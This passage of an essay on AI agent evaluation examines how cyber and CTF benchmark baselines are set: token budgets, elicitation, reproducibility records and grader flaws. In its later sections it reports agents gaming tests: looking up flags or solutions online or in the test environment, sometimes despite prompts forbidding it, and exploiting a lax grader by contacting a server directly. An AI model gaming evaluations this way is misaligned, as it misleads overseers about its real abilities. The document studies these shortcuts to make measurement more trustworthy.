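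The evidence therefore doesn't support the popular claim that Palisade tripled DeepMind's score through better elicitation. The comparison within Palisade's own paper is much stronger. The same model's score on the same 85 tasks rose from 31% to 84% in a single attempt, a gap of 45 tasks that neither luck nor a different task list can explain. Memorised flags are also a weaker objection here because both agents ran on GPT-4o, though a better scaffold might make memorised flags easier to use.

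A modest version of the case against EnIGMA's explanation also holds. A plain agent solved 76 tasks in one attempt, so interactive tools aren't necessary to solve more than 72. This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because the team never added them to its own agent. They might have helped it solve the last few tasks or use fewer turns.

In early 2024, InterCode-CTF seemed to show the limits of language models. By 2025, Google itself had found it "largely saturated", with little difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Better models were part of the reason, but Palisade achieved most of the improvement with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

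### When a failure only means that the budget ran out

Scoring an attempt as a failure because it hit its limit confuses an unfinished attempt with an inability to solve the task. The agents that found a flag but had no turn left to submit it are a small example. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 commands for each of 50 hacking challenges. The team took some care over elicitation, using both its own scaffold and one from the company that wrote the challenges. The model solved six of the ten challenges at the two easier levels and five of the 40 at the two harder ones. It may well have been unable to solve the other 35 harder challenges, but because it was limited to 30 commands, the results don't show whether it was stuck or partway to a solution.

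McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, studied the problem on a large scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They measured inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, in tokens. In their main experiment, they tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, using the same simple ReAct scaffold for every model. When a session grew too long for the model's memory, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. They also reused AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other. In all, the study covered twelve models, the newest being Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026.

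Each model made five independent attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had scored. In both conditions it could submit up to 999 answers, unless it first ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. The cyber data came from a similar set-up with oracle feedback only.

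| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Average gain over the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
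| HealthBench | medicine | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs | hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million | not calculated |
| The Last Ones | attack on a simulated company | 1 | 100 million | not calculated |

The last column depends heavily on what counts as the usual token budget. For TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues started from 7.3 million tokens, their estimate for the longest time limit in published tests, so there was little left to gain. AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, starts from one million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by ten million. These results can both be true because they start from different budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

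In the cyber exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. To decide this, the team measured how fast the score was rising over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here y is the score in percentage points at a given budget, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. The team counts a model as still improving if g is at least one point. This test is easy to pass because each model makes 355 attempts (five at each of 71 tasks), and two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough. So "all ten were still improving" rules out a complete plateau, but the gains could be very small.

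Other figures suggest that the gains were larger than that minimum. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular report that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last.

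McFadyen and colleagues then examined how newer models had improved on older ones. They counted a cyber task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. They estimated by regression that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to reach a task of average difficulty. Of the 71 tasks, 27 were within reach of every model, and on those the newest needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest. A low budget would capture much of the improvement in efficiency but miss some of the improvement in reach, because harder tasks tend to need longer attempts.

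AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds 12 hours, which AISI earlier gave as the length of the longest task in the suite.

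A larger token budget does not prevent every failure. Among failed attempts with oracle feedback, 39% had run out of tokens on TerminalBench, about 14% on FrontierMath, and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In nearly all the other failures, the agent had started repeatedly submitting the same wrong answer. More tokens would probably not have helped those attempts, although a different scaffold might have. An evaluator who records why each attempt ended can therefore tell fairly easily whether a low score reflects the budget.

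### Matched limits and large limits

People disagree about what a baseline's budget should be because they use baselines for different purposes. A plain agent used as a control needs the same limits as the new system, while one used to measure what a model can do needs limits large enough that they no longer determine the result.

AISI has tested models both with and without a token limit. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its study of long-term trends so that results stayed comparable, while acknowledging that the limit held models back. The limit was also useful because, without it, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task at which models begin to fail.

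But the choice of limit can affect the results even when every model gets the same one. AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets, and that its estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when every model had 50 million tokens than when every model had 2.5 million. A matched comparison at 2.5 million tokens is therefore a fair test of which model does more with that budget, but a poor measure of how fast capabilities are growing.

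The two sides can share the same data if evaluators report a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues let every attempt run up to the large limit and recorded when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget t is then

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of attempts that succeeded within } t \text{ tokens}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

for tasks that an agent either solves or fails. One set of long attempts supplies the whole curve. Here is an invented example with a plain agent and a specialised system that run on the same model:

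| Token limit | Plain agent | Specialised system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| 5 million | 45% | 54% | 9 points |
| 10 million | 52% | 59% | 7 points |
| 25 million | 61% | 64% | 3 points |
| 50 million | 68% | 68% | 0 points |

A researcher who needs a control can compare the two systems across a row of the table. At 5 million tokens, the specialised system is nine points ahead. Reading down a column shows the model's capability, which is at least 68% and has not levelled off. A researcher who tested only at 5 million tokens would conclude that the scaffold adds nine points, and one who tested only at 50 million would conclude that it adds nothing. The whole table shows that the scaffold saves tokens but has not so far solved more tasks. The plain agent needs about twice the budget to match the specialised system at 5 million.

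Using a long attempt to estimate an agent's score at a low budget gives only an approximation, as it did in Dhakal and colleagues' cost check on XBOW. An agent that knows it has only a million tokens may hurry, skip some checks or submit a guess. If a claim depends on the score at a particular low budget, a separate run at that budget would be worthwhile.

An agent's score also depends on how it divides its token budget. Fifty million tokens could cover one long attempt or ten shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Dividing the maximum budget among ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from restarting, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short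 attempts than with one long one. Repeated attempts were among the cheapest ways to improve a baseline in 2024. For current models, one long attempt may be a better use of the money, at least on tasks where progress builds over many steps, though nobody has published this comparison for the cyber exercises.

Large budgets are expensive but not prohibitive. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. Irregular suggests choosing a limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for almost anything to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra money goes on attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest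 cost per success is a sensible limit for estimating whether an attack would be profitable. It is less suitable for estimating the worst that a well-funded attacker could do, because an agent may solve some hard tasks only with a larger budget.

Most published results can't be placed on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 34 did not state the number of attempts per task.

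### Tuning on the test

The most serious objection to this effort is that it can tune the agent to the test tasks. Palisade's team read the logs from InterCode-CTF, installed the packages that its agents had tried to use, tested several designs and reported the best one's score on the same tasks. The paper describes no separate set of tasks for development. Some of the 95% may therefore come from fitting the agent to these 85 tasks, and the same agent might do worse on 85 new ones of equal difficulty.

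I would not expect this to account for most of the improvement.

Most of the changes, such as a longer memory and valid commands, would help an agent on almost any command-line task. Without the extra packages, the most obvious sign of tailoring, the agent solved only three fewer tasks.

Researchers can still guard against the problem by splitting the tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one model writes a scaffold for another, tries it on a validation set, studies the mistakes and revises it. The final score comes from a hidden test set that isn't used for the revisions. Splitting only 85 tasks leaves few for the final test, so with a small suite it may be better to freeze the finished agent and run it on a different benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) more cautiously used general-purpose scaffolds and made only changes that would apply to AI research broadly.

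Sometimes the only honest option is to leave a result out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) omits one model's score on university-level hacking challenges because the model was trained on them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) dropped a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark after its logs showed a data leak.

Tuning a baseline on the test tasks is less of a problem when the baseline serves as a control and both sides had the same opportunity to tune. A team that spent months adjusting its own system on those tasks has little reason to object if someone adjusts the plain agent on them too. Both scores may overestimate ability on new tasks, but comparing them is fairer than comparing a tuned system with a neglected control.

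### Telling the agent whether it was right

Another objection is that a simple baseline may get feedback that the other agents lack. Yang and colleagues designed InterCode's "Try Again" agent to continue until it got the right answer or ran out of turns, whereas their ReAct and Plan & Solve agents had to decide for themselves when they had finished. In most real tasks, an agent gets no signal that its answer is right.

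The size of this advantage varies. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25 points to the first-answer score with oracle feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

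The objection is weaker for capture-the-flag tasks. Players can normally check a flag on the contest website, and a long random string is practically impossible to guess. Feedback becomes a problem when the model has seen old flags in training, because the agent can then submit remembered strings until one works. The cyber data in the AISI study has no condition without feedback, so it cannot show how much feedback helped the agents. A comparison between two systems must at least give both the same feedback and the same number of submissions.

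### When a simple agent stops being simple

Each improvement to a simple agent adds some complexity. Palisade's final version had an operating system designed for hacking, a tool that contestants commonly use for cryptography challenges, and a second model to write its plan. A reader could reasonably ask whether this was still a simple baseline or a rival system labelled as one.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) goes further. Its developers collected the problems that models had with tools such as decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something like source code. They then wrote specific hints that the agent receives when it calls the relevant tool. That may be a good way to build a hacking agent, but it means the score partly reflects the developers' expertise.

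A workable boundary separates removing obstacles from supplying solutions. Installing a missing package, showing the agent its full history or fixing the format of its commands lets the model use knowledge it already has. A hint about how to handle a particular kind of challenge adds knowledge the model may lack. Palisade's cryptography tool is a borderline case because it is an ordinary program any contestant could download, but it also contains ready-made help with one type of task. The easiest way to handle such a tool is to publish the agent's scores with and without it.

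Elicitation also has no natural end. OpenAI made 16 attempts at every hacking challenge, reported pass@12 and still described its results as likely lower bounds, because a better scaffold might raise them substantially. If a baseline had to be the best possible simple agent, nobody could ever publish one. Palisade's work suggests a more realistic stopping point. After ReAct&Plan, the team tried the more elaborate Tree of Thoughts on the remaining tasks, and it did not improve the result. An agent has had a fair chance once the obvious faults in its logs are gone and another general change or a doubling of the budget adds little, even if somebody later improves it.

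## The baseline as a record that others can rerun

On a third view, a score is a baseline only if an outsider can tell exactly what the team ran and can run it again. People need to know what a baseline was before they can improve on it. That information is incomplete for the comparison between DeepMind's 29% and Palisade's 95% on InterCode-CTF, because Palisade's paper does not make clear how many tasks and attempts the 29% was based on.

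Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a typical case in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. Two reports gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and after an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which to cite. One team had used the official scaffold and the other its own, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since moved its version label. Ten points is about the size of the residual Dhakal and colleagues calculated for MAPTA, so a gap like this can decide whether a new architecture looks useful.

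A team can also lose track of why its own results changed. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compares two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 100 prompts, with a second, more detailed set of records for 23 of them. In the first set, the two systems tied on those 23 prompts with an average score of 0.457. In the second, NanoBot averaged 0.348 and OpenClaw 0.261. OpenClaw's outcome had changed on eight prompts and NanoBot's on ten, and the records do not show whether the agents had run again, the environment had changed or someone had rescored the answers. The team was right not to pool the two sets, but nobody can say which is the better baseline.

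The best argument for this view is that people will use a baseline to judge systems that don't exist yet, and whoever builds those systems will need to match its conditions. Readers also need a record of those conditions to check claims about a matched budget or a fair effort at elicitation. If somebody finds a fault in a grader two years later, a record is the only way to work out which published scores it affected.

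### Saving the benchmark

A committed benchmark state is the exact set of tasks, environments, repairs and grading code, saved under identifiers that cannot change unnoticed.

The first identifier is the code commit. Most benchmarks are kept in a Git repository, which stores each version of the files as a commit and labels it with a hash, a string calculated from the contents and their history. Changing one character produces a different hash. "Commit 7c1e94a" therefore refers to one version, while "the XBOW suite" could mean whatever its maintainers published most recently. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), a security benchmark built on real software, creates a new snapshot for every commit that updates a target's files, because an update may add or remove a vulnerability. Snapshots can also include checks that the code and servers still work, so a user can rule out a broken environment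 before attributing a failure to the agent.

The commit fixes which tasks are in the benchmark, but the team may not have attempted them all, so it should also list the tasks it left out and explain why. Even the size of a well-known suite can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues introduced Cybench with 40 tasks, while *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a full set of 39. An agent that solved 20 tasks would score 50% out of 40 and 51.3% out of 39. The difference is much larger when a team leaves out many tasks without disclosing it.

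The benchmark software usually runs each hacking task in a container, which it starts from an image. The image is a packaged copy of an operating system with the programs and files that the task needs. People often refer to images by tags such as `bakery/oven:latest`, but the publisher can attach a tag to a different image at any time. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get a newer web server without the vulnerability that the task depends on. A digest is safer because software calculates it from the image, so a changed image gets a different digest.

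Publishing the recipe for an image is not enough either, because builds from the same recipe can differ. Under the instructions for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, users build the image themselves, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that its digest will vary between builds. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe reducing this variation by adding package locks, which fix the version of each software package the build installs. A digest only identifies an image, so the team also has to keep a copy where others can get it.

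Local repairs can make up a large part of the benchmark state. About 40 of the 104 XBOW targets needed repairs to their images or build process before Dhakal and colleagues could run the whole suite. If none of those 40 had worked and the team had counted them as failures, no agent could have scored above 61.5%, below the 67.3% that Codex averaged on GPT-5. If the team had dropped them, the score would have been out of 64 targets.

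The team released its repairs as a patch, a file that lists every changed line. Others can apply the same changes or check whether any of them made a task easier. But the repaired suite differs from the copies that other papers used, so some of MAPTA's lead over Codex could come from those differences.

A repair can also remove the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit. Targets are often vulnerable because their software is old, so updating a package to fix a broken build may remove the vulnerability. The AI Security Institute uses Inspect Cyber, its software for packaging hacking tasks, to promote checks that tasks are solvable. One easy check is to run a known solution against the repaired target, although this cannot show that the task is as hard as before.

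The grader should have its own version number and a plain description of its rule for accepting answers. *Beyond Success Rate* accepts a flag in upper or lower case, even inside a longer answer. A grader that required an exact match would reject some of the same submissions.

The record should also include the random seed for the flags. A seed is a starting number from which a random-number generator produces the same sequence every time. CVE-Bench used to have fixed secrets in its code, which a new model might have learned in training. Zhu and colleagues changed it so that the containers generate the secrets at the start of a run from a seed the user can set. With the same seed, another team can recreate the flags and investigate, for example, whether an odd character in one broke an otherwise correct script. But anyone who has the seed can work out the flags, so a team that wants a new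 measurement should choose a new seed.

### Recording the agent

A model's name often doesn't identify which version was tested. Names such as "gpt-4o" are aliases, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that providers silently point them to newer versions, so two papers written six months apart may have tested different models under the same name. The record should give the most specific identifier available and the dates of the run. It should also name the company that served the model, because providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or with compressed weights that perform worse.

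The same problem affects scaffolds, particularly commercial coding assistants that change often. Dhakal and colleagues give the exact versions of theirs (Codex 0.142.5, OpenCode 1.17.7 and Pi 8.1.2) and publish their prompts and configurations. Some teams may prefer to publish only a hash of the prompt, which lets someone who already has the text confirm that it matches. But others can't recover the prompt from its hash, so they need the full text to rerun the baseline.

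The record should include the agent's tools and limits because they affect what it can do and when it has to stop. A token limit is easier to reproduce than a dollar limit, which depends on the price used to calculate spending. Dhakal and colleagues set a limit of $1.50 per task for GPT-5.2, but their software enforced it with a placeholder estimate of the model's price, so another team that applied $1.50 at the official price could stop the agent after a different number of tokens.

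Finally, the record needs to include the rule for combining attempts into a score. *Beyond Success Rate* allowed three flag submissions within each attempt and averaged the results of three complete runs. A reader who knew only that the agent had "three attempts" might mistake the score for a best-of-three result.

This invented record fits the whole description of a run into one table:

| Field | Entry |
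|---|---|
| Benchmark | BakeryCTF 2.1.0, commit `7c1e94a` |
| Tasks | 48 of 50; task 17 needs a website that has closed, task 33 has no working solution |
| Images | 48 digests in `images.lock`, with copies in a public archive |
| Repairs | `repairs.patch`, six tasks; known solutions solve all 48 afterwards |
| Grader | version 1.4, exact match, three submissions per attempt |
| Flags | new for every attempt, seeds 4127 and 4128 |
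| Model | `crumb-large-2026-08-14`, from its developer, 2–5 September 2026 |
| Settings | medium reasoning effort, default temperature |
| Scaffold | Whisk 3.2.0, commit `e04b7d1` |
| Prompt | default, full text in `prompt.txt` |
| Tools | shell and Python, no internet access |
| Limits | 5 million tokens or two hours per attempt |
| Combining rule | average pass@1 over two runs |
| Result | 29 and 31 tasks solved, average 62.5% |

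A reader who disagrees with one of the choices can often adjust the result. For example, someone who thinks the two missing tasks should count as failures can recalculate the score as 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Most of this takes little effort to record once the software collects it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two existing scaffolds, with about 30 lines of code each, to save such a record at the end of every run.

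### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported how much of this information well-known papers give. They examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and four that introduced static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes code without acting in an environment. They also examined each paper's public code repository.

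Each paper received a score on five fields. Benchmark identity covers the version, task list and grader. The harness covers the scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment image. Inference settings include the model, sampling method, run date and combining rule. Cost means tokens, time or money, and the failure breakdown requires a count of failures by type. A field scored 1 if the paper disclosed it, 0.5 if the paper disclosed part of it and 0 if the paper left it out. The overall score is the average score across the fields that apply.

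| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest, so none scored 1 on the harness field. Several gave tags, and many gave neither. A reader with the right tasks and scaffold still could not have confirmed that the environment was the same.

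Agent papers score lower on average than static papers because of cost, benchmark identity and the failure breakdown. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead suggest that the harness field, which static papers don't have, lowers the agent average. But in their own figures the harness field averages 0.44, so leaving it out would lower the agent average from 0.38 to 0.36.

The exact numbers are uncertain because one auditor scored each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Three half-point changes, all to agent papers, would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. A generally stricter or more lenient auditor could change more. The paper also contradicts itself on one score, giving all eight agent papers 0.5 for benchmark identity in the text but giving AgentBench 1 in the table.

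The sample limits what the audit can show. It includes no hacking benchmark, and papers that introduce benchmarks may disclose different things from later papers that compare agents on them. The SWE-bench paper scored 0 on the harness field partly because it tested models without an agent scaffold. Still, McFadyen and colleagues found similar omissions in a larger and more varied sample.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers. All the zeros came from omissions, which suggests that better recording software would help more than stricter reviewers.

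Government bodies have begun to recommend such records. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2, for public comment until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". The voluntary guide covers both language models and agents.

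The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July with advice for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and often refers readers to it for more detail. It advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, provider, commit hash and settings. It also recommends version numbers that distinguish a changed design from a bug fix. The document formally excludes agent evaluations from its scope but notes that many of its practices also apply to them.

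### How small changes alter a score

The first version of CVE-Bench shows how much a grader's version can matter. Some of its tasks required the agent to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received one. A GPT-4o agent kept solving one of these tasks even though it was fairly complex, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agent was contacting the server directly. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. The fix affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

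The second major fix concerned attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause. The old grader checked the database log for a pause command, but a database can log a query without executing that part of it. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

These are the largest declines, so other agents may have lost less. But the two fixes together affected 12 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. A new agent that scores lower on version 2.0 than an old one did on version 1 might well be better at hacking.

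Zhu and colleagues also fixed problems that could give the same agent different results on different days. For example, the web application and the grader could start in the wrong order. The team corrected this and chose more conservative timeouts and retry counts.

Other changes alter what the score means without changing the tasks. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* documents 11 security and programming tasks for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and lists three updates between February and May 2026. The May update fixed a bug in which the software used each task's turn limit as the limit on how many answers (flags) an agent could submit. An agent that should have had 20 turns could therefore submit 20 answers and continue past turn 20.

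The April update replaced the default agent, which could get stuck when a provider's content filter kept blocking it. The new agent also reminds a stalled model to submit its answer, and the developers note that this may lead models to submit earlier. The changelog doesn't include scores from before and after these updates, so the size of their effect is unknown.

One command-line option can change what a 3CB score measures. By default, the software runs each task ten times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a user sets the number of repeats without also setting the combining rule, the software reports the average. A hypothetical agent that solves every task half the time would score about 99.9% under the default rule and 50% under averaging. The description "3CB with ten repeats" would be accurate for both scores.

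GPT-4o scored about 82% in a single run of the Inspect version, compared with 73% in the original paper. The developers warn that the two scores are hard to compare because the prompts and ways of communicating with the model differed. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard error was 11.6 points with only 11 tasks.

### What nobody can freeze

Even a team that saves every file can't control a hosted model. The provider may change how it serves the model, or retire it and make an exact rerun impossible. Open models are safer in this respect, because a team can save the weights and the software that runs them. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that self-hosted models are particularly at risk of running in a degraded state. It suggests comparing a few results with published scores before the full evaluation.

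Hosted models also vary from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because the way a provider groups requests can affect the output. A rerun should therefore count as successful if it produces a similar score, even if the agent does not solve exactly the same tasks.

Runs against live targets are even harder to repeat. One 3CB task involves GitHub, and Palisade had to drop 12 InterCode-CTF tasks because the internet resources they needed had disappeared. The problem also applies to Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which tests models on real phones, databases, online services and networks with no planted vulnerabilities. According to *FrontierCyber*, every run still starts from the same configuration and has the same objective.

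Irregular does this with dated snapshots. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that a snapshot fixes the challenges, system versions, goals, setups, checks and scoring rules, but what people know about the real software being tested can still change. A vulnerability that was secret in June may have a public write-up by September, and finding it then takes much less skill. Help Net Security therefore reports that scores are comparable only within the same snapshot and at the same time.

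The most useful remedy is to run the old agent again beside the new one. Suppose a plain agent scored 60% in March and a specialised system scores 72% in September. If the plain agent now scores 67% on the same hosted model, the new system's lead is five points, and the other seven points of the apparent 12-point gain probably come from changes to the model or the targets, or from luck. If the provider has retired the model, the team can run both systems on a current one. The March score can then serve as a historical reference but no longer as a control.

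Stored transcripts help when a rerun is impossible. If a team saved every command and response, someone could check which old CVE-Bench attempts actually extracted data from the database. But a transcript can't show whether an agent that used a shortcut would have found the intended attack if the shortcut had been closed.

Publishing hacking transcripts also risks distributing working exploits. For that reason, Dhakal and colleagues withheld the raw logs from their study, but they released a table of all 1,456 attempts and two transcripts with the flags removed. Outsiders can recalculate every score from the table, but they can't check how the agents got most of their flags. Giving trusted reviewers access to the full logs would be a reasonable compromise.

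How long a baseline must stay rerunnable depends on its use. When one team runs a plain agent and a new system in the same week, on the same model and the same copy of the tasks, the comparison can be sound even if the model is no longer available a month later. A reference score that others will cite for years needs to stay rerunnable for much longer, because later readers have no second run from the same week to compare it with.

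### A well-documented mistake

A team can fill in every field of the record and still have a wrong result. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe disclosure as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their checking program would accept a temperature of 999, because it tests only whether the entry is a number. The old CVE-Bench had a more serious problem: in two of its tasks, the grader counted a failed login as a success. Even if a team had saved the commit, the digests and the seed, everyone who repeated the run would have reproduced the same false successes.

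A rerun repeats the errors of the original, so agreement between reruns is weak evidence that a score is right. The record is useful because it gives a sceptic something specific to inspect. Once someone has found the login error, they can use the grader's commit hash to tell which results it affects. Without the hash, every CVE-Bench score from that period is in doubt.

I also think it is too strict, as a general rule, to call a baseline credible only if a stranger can rerun it. Some evaluators keep their tasks private so that models cannot learn them in training, and a careful private test may measure ability better than a public suite whose solutions are all online. These evaluators can publish hashes of their tasks and grader before the run and show the files to an outside reviewer. The reviewer can use the hashes to confirm that nobody changed the files afterwards, but must read the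 files and the logs to find out whether the agent earned its score.

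## The baseline as an audited result

A plain agent's score may include tasks it never really solved, even if the agent has the right model and budget, someone has fixed the obvious faults in its scaffold, and anyone can rerun it. On the fourth view, a score should not serve as a baseline until someone has checked how the agent got its passes.

The best argument for this view is that no other safeguard catches a looked-up answer. A rerun on the same setup leaves the same answers available. Matched conditions give two agents the same opportunity to look up answers, but one may do so far more often. Elicitation can make the problem worse, because every extra tool, attempt and token gives an agent another chance to come across the answer. A team that picks the highest-scoring plain agent as its control may be picking the one that looked up the most answers.

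Models with the same score can differ widely in how often they appear to have looked for the answer. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues gave 23 hacking tasks to a range of models, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19. GPT-5.5 showed signs of having looked for the answer in four of its passes, and Opus 4.8 in eleven.

### What a pass should prove

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that let a reader infer ability from a pass. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A hacking task fails this condition if someone has left the flag in a file that the agent can open without hacking anything. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent has completed the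 task. The old CVE-Bench grader failed this condition because it counted a pause command in the database log as proof of a successful attack.

The team turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. Its most striking finding is that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while an agent running on GPT-4o scores 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking database as it is. The grader checks whether the database has changed, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them.

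This is a real and surprisingly high floor. The GPT-4o agent may have earned its 35% on quite different tasks, so the floor does not show that the agent was useless, but nobody could tell from the score alone. The same trick would score very low on the retail tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, changes to websites since the benchmark's release lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

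Cybench met every checklist item for task validity and outcome validity, and lost points only for reporting, partly because it had no measures against contamination. Yet the eleven suspicious passes by Opus 4.8 came from Cybench tasks. The checklist covers a benchmark's design, but a score also depends on what the team running the benchmark lets the agent access. In its own tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible.

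### Twenty-two models on Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company, published their study in July 2026. They ran 22 models from seven developers with the same scaffold on the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. The agent could run commands and Python code, search the web and open web pages. It had 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task.

Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave no instructions about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test environment. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. This produced 1,518 transcripts. The team excluded the 23 from Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt, because in most of them the model stopped without doing anything.

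The team looked for two kinds of shortcut: searching the web for a published solution or flag, and searching the agent's own environment for the answer or the grading files. It did not count general research on a hacking technique as a shortcut, or an attack that extracted the flag from the target itself, which is the point of the exercise.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript first. A program then searched for suspicious patterns, and Sonnet reconsidered anything that only the program had flagged. Finally, a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts. The team added the later stages after noticing that the model missed shortcuts in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111 messages, so the model alone would have audited them poorly. The team did not measure how accurate the complete process was.

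| Prompt | Attempts | Passes | Clean solves | Pass rate | Clean-solve rate | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The last column includes shortcuts that did not lead to a pass. Under the plain prompt, 78 of the 210 passes were not clean, so the pass rate of 41.5% falls to a clean-solve rate of 26.1%. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528 tried a shortcut at least once, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed no tasks under that prompt.

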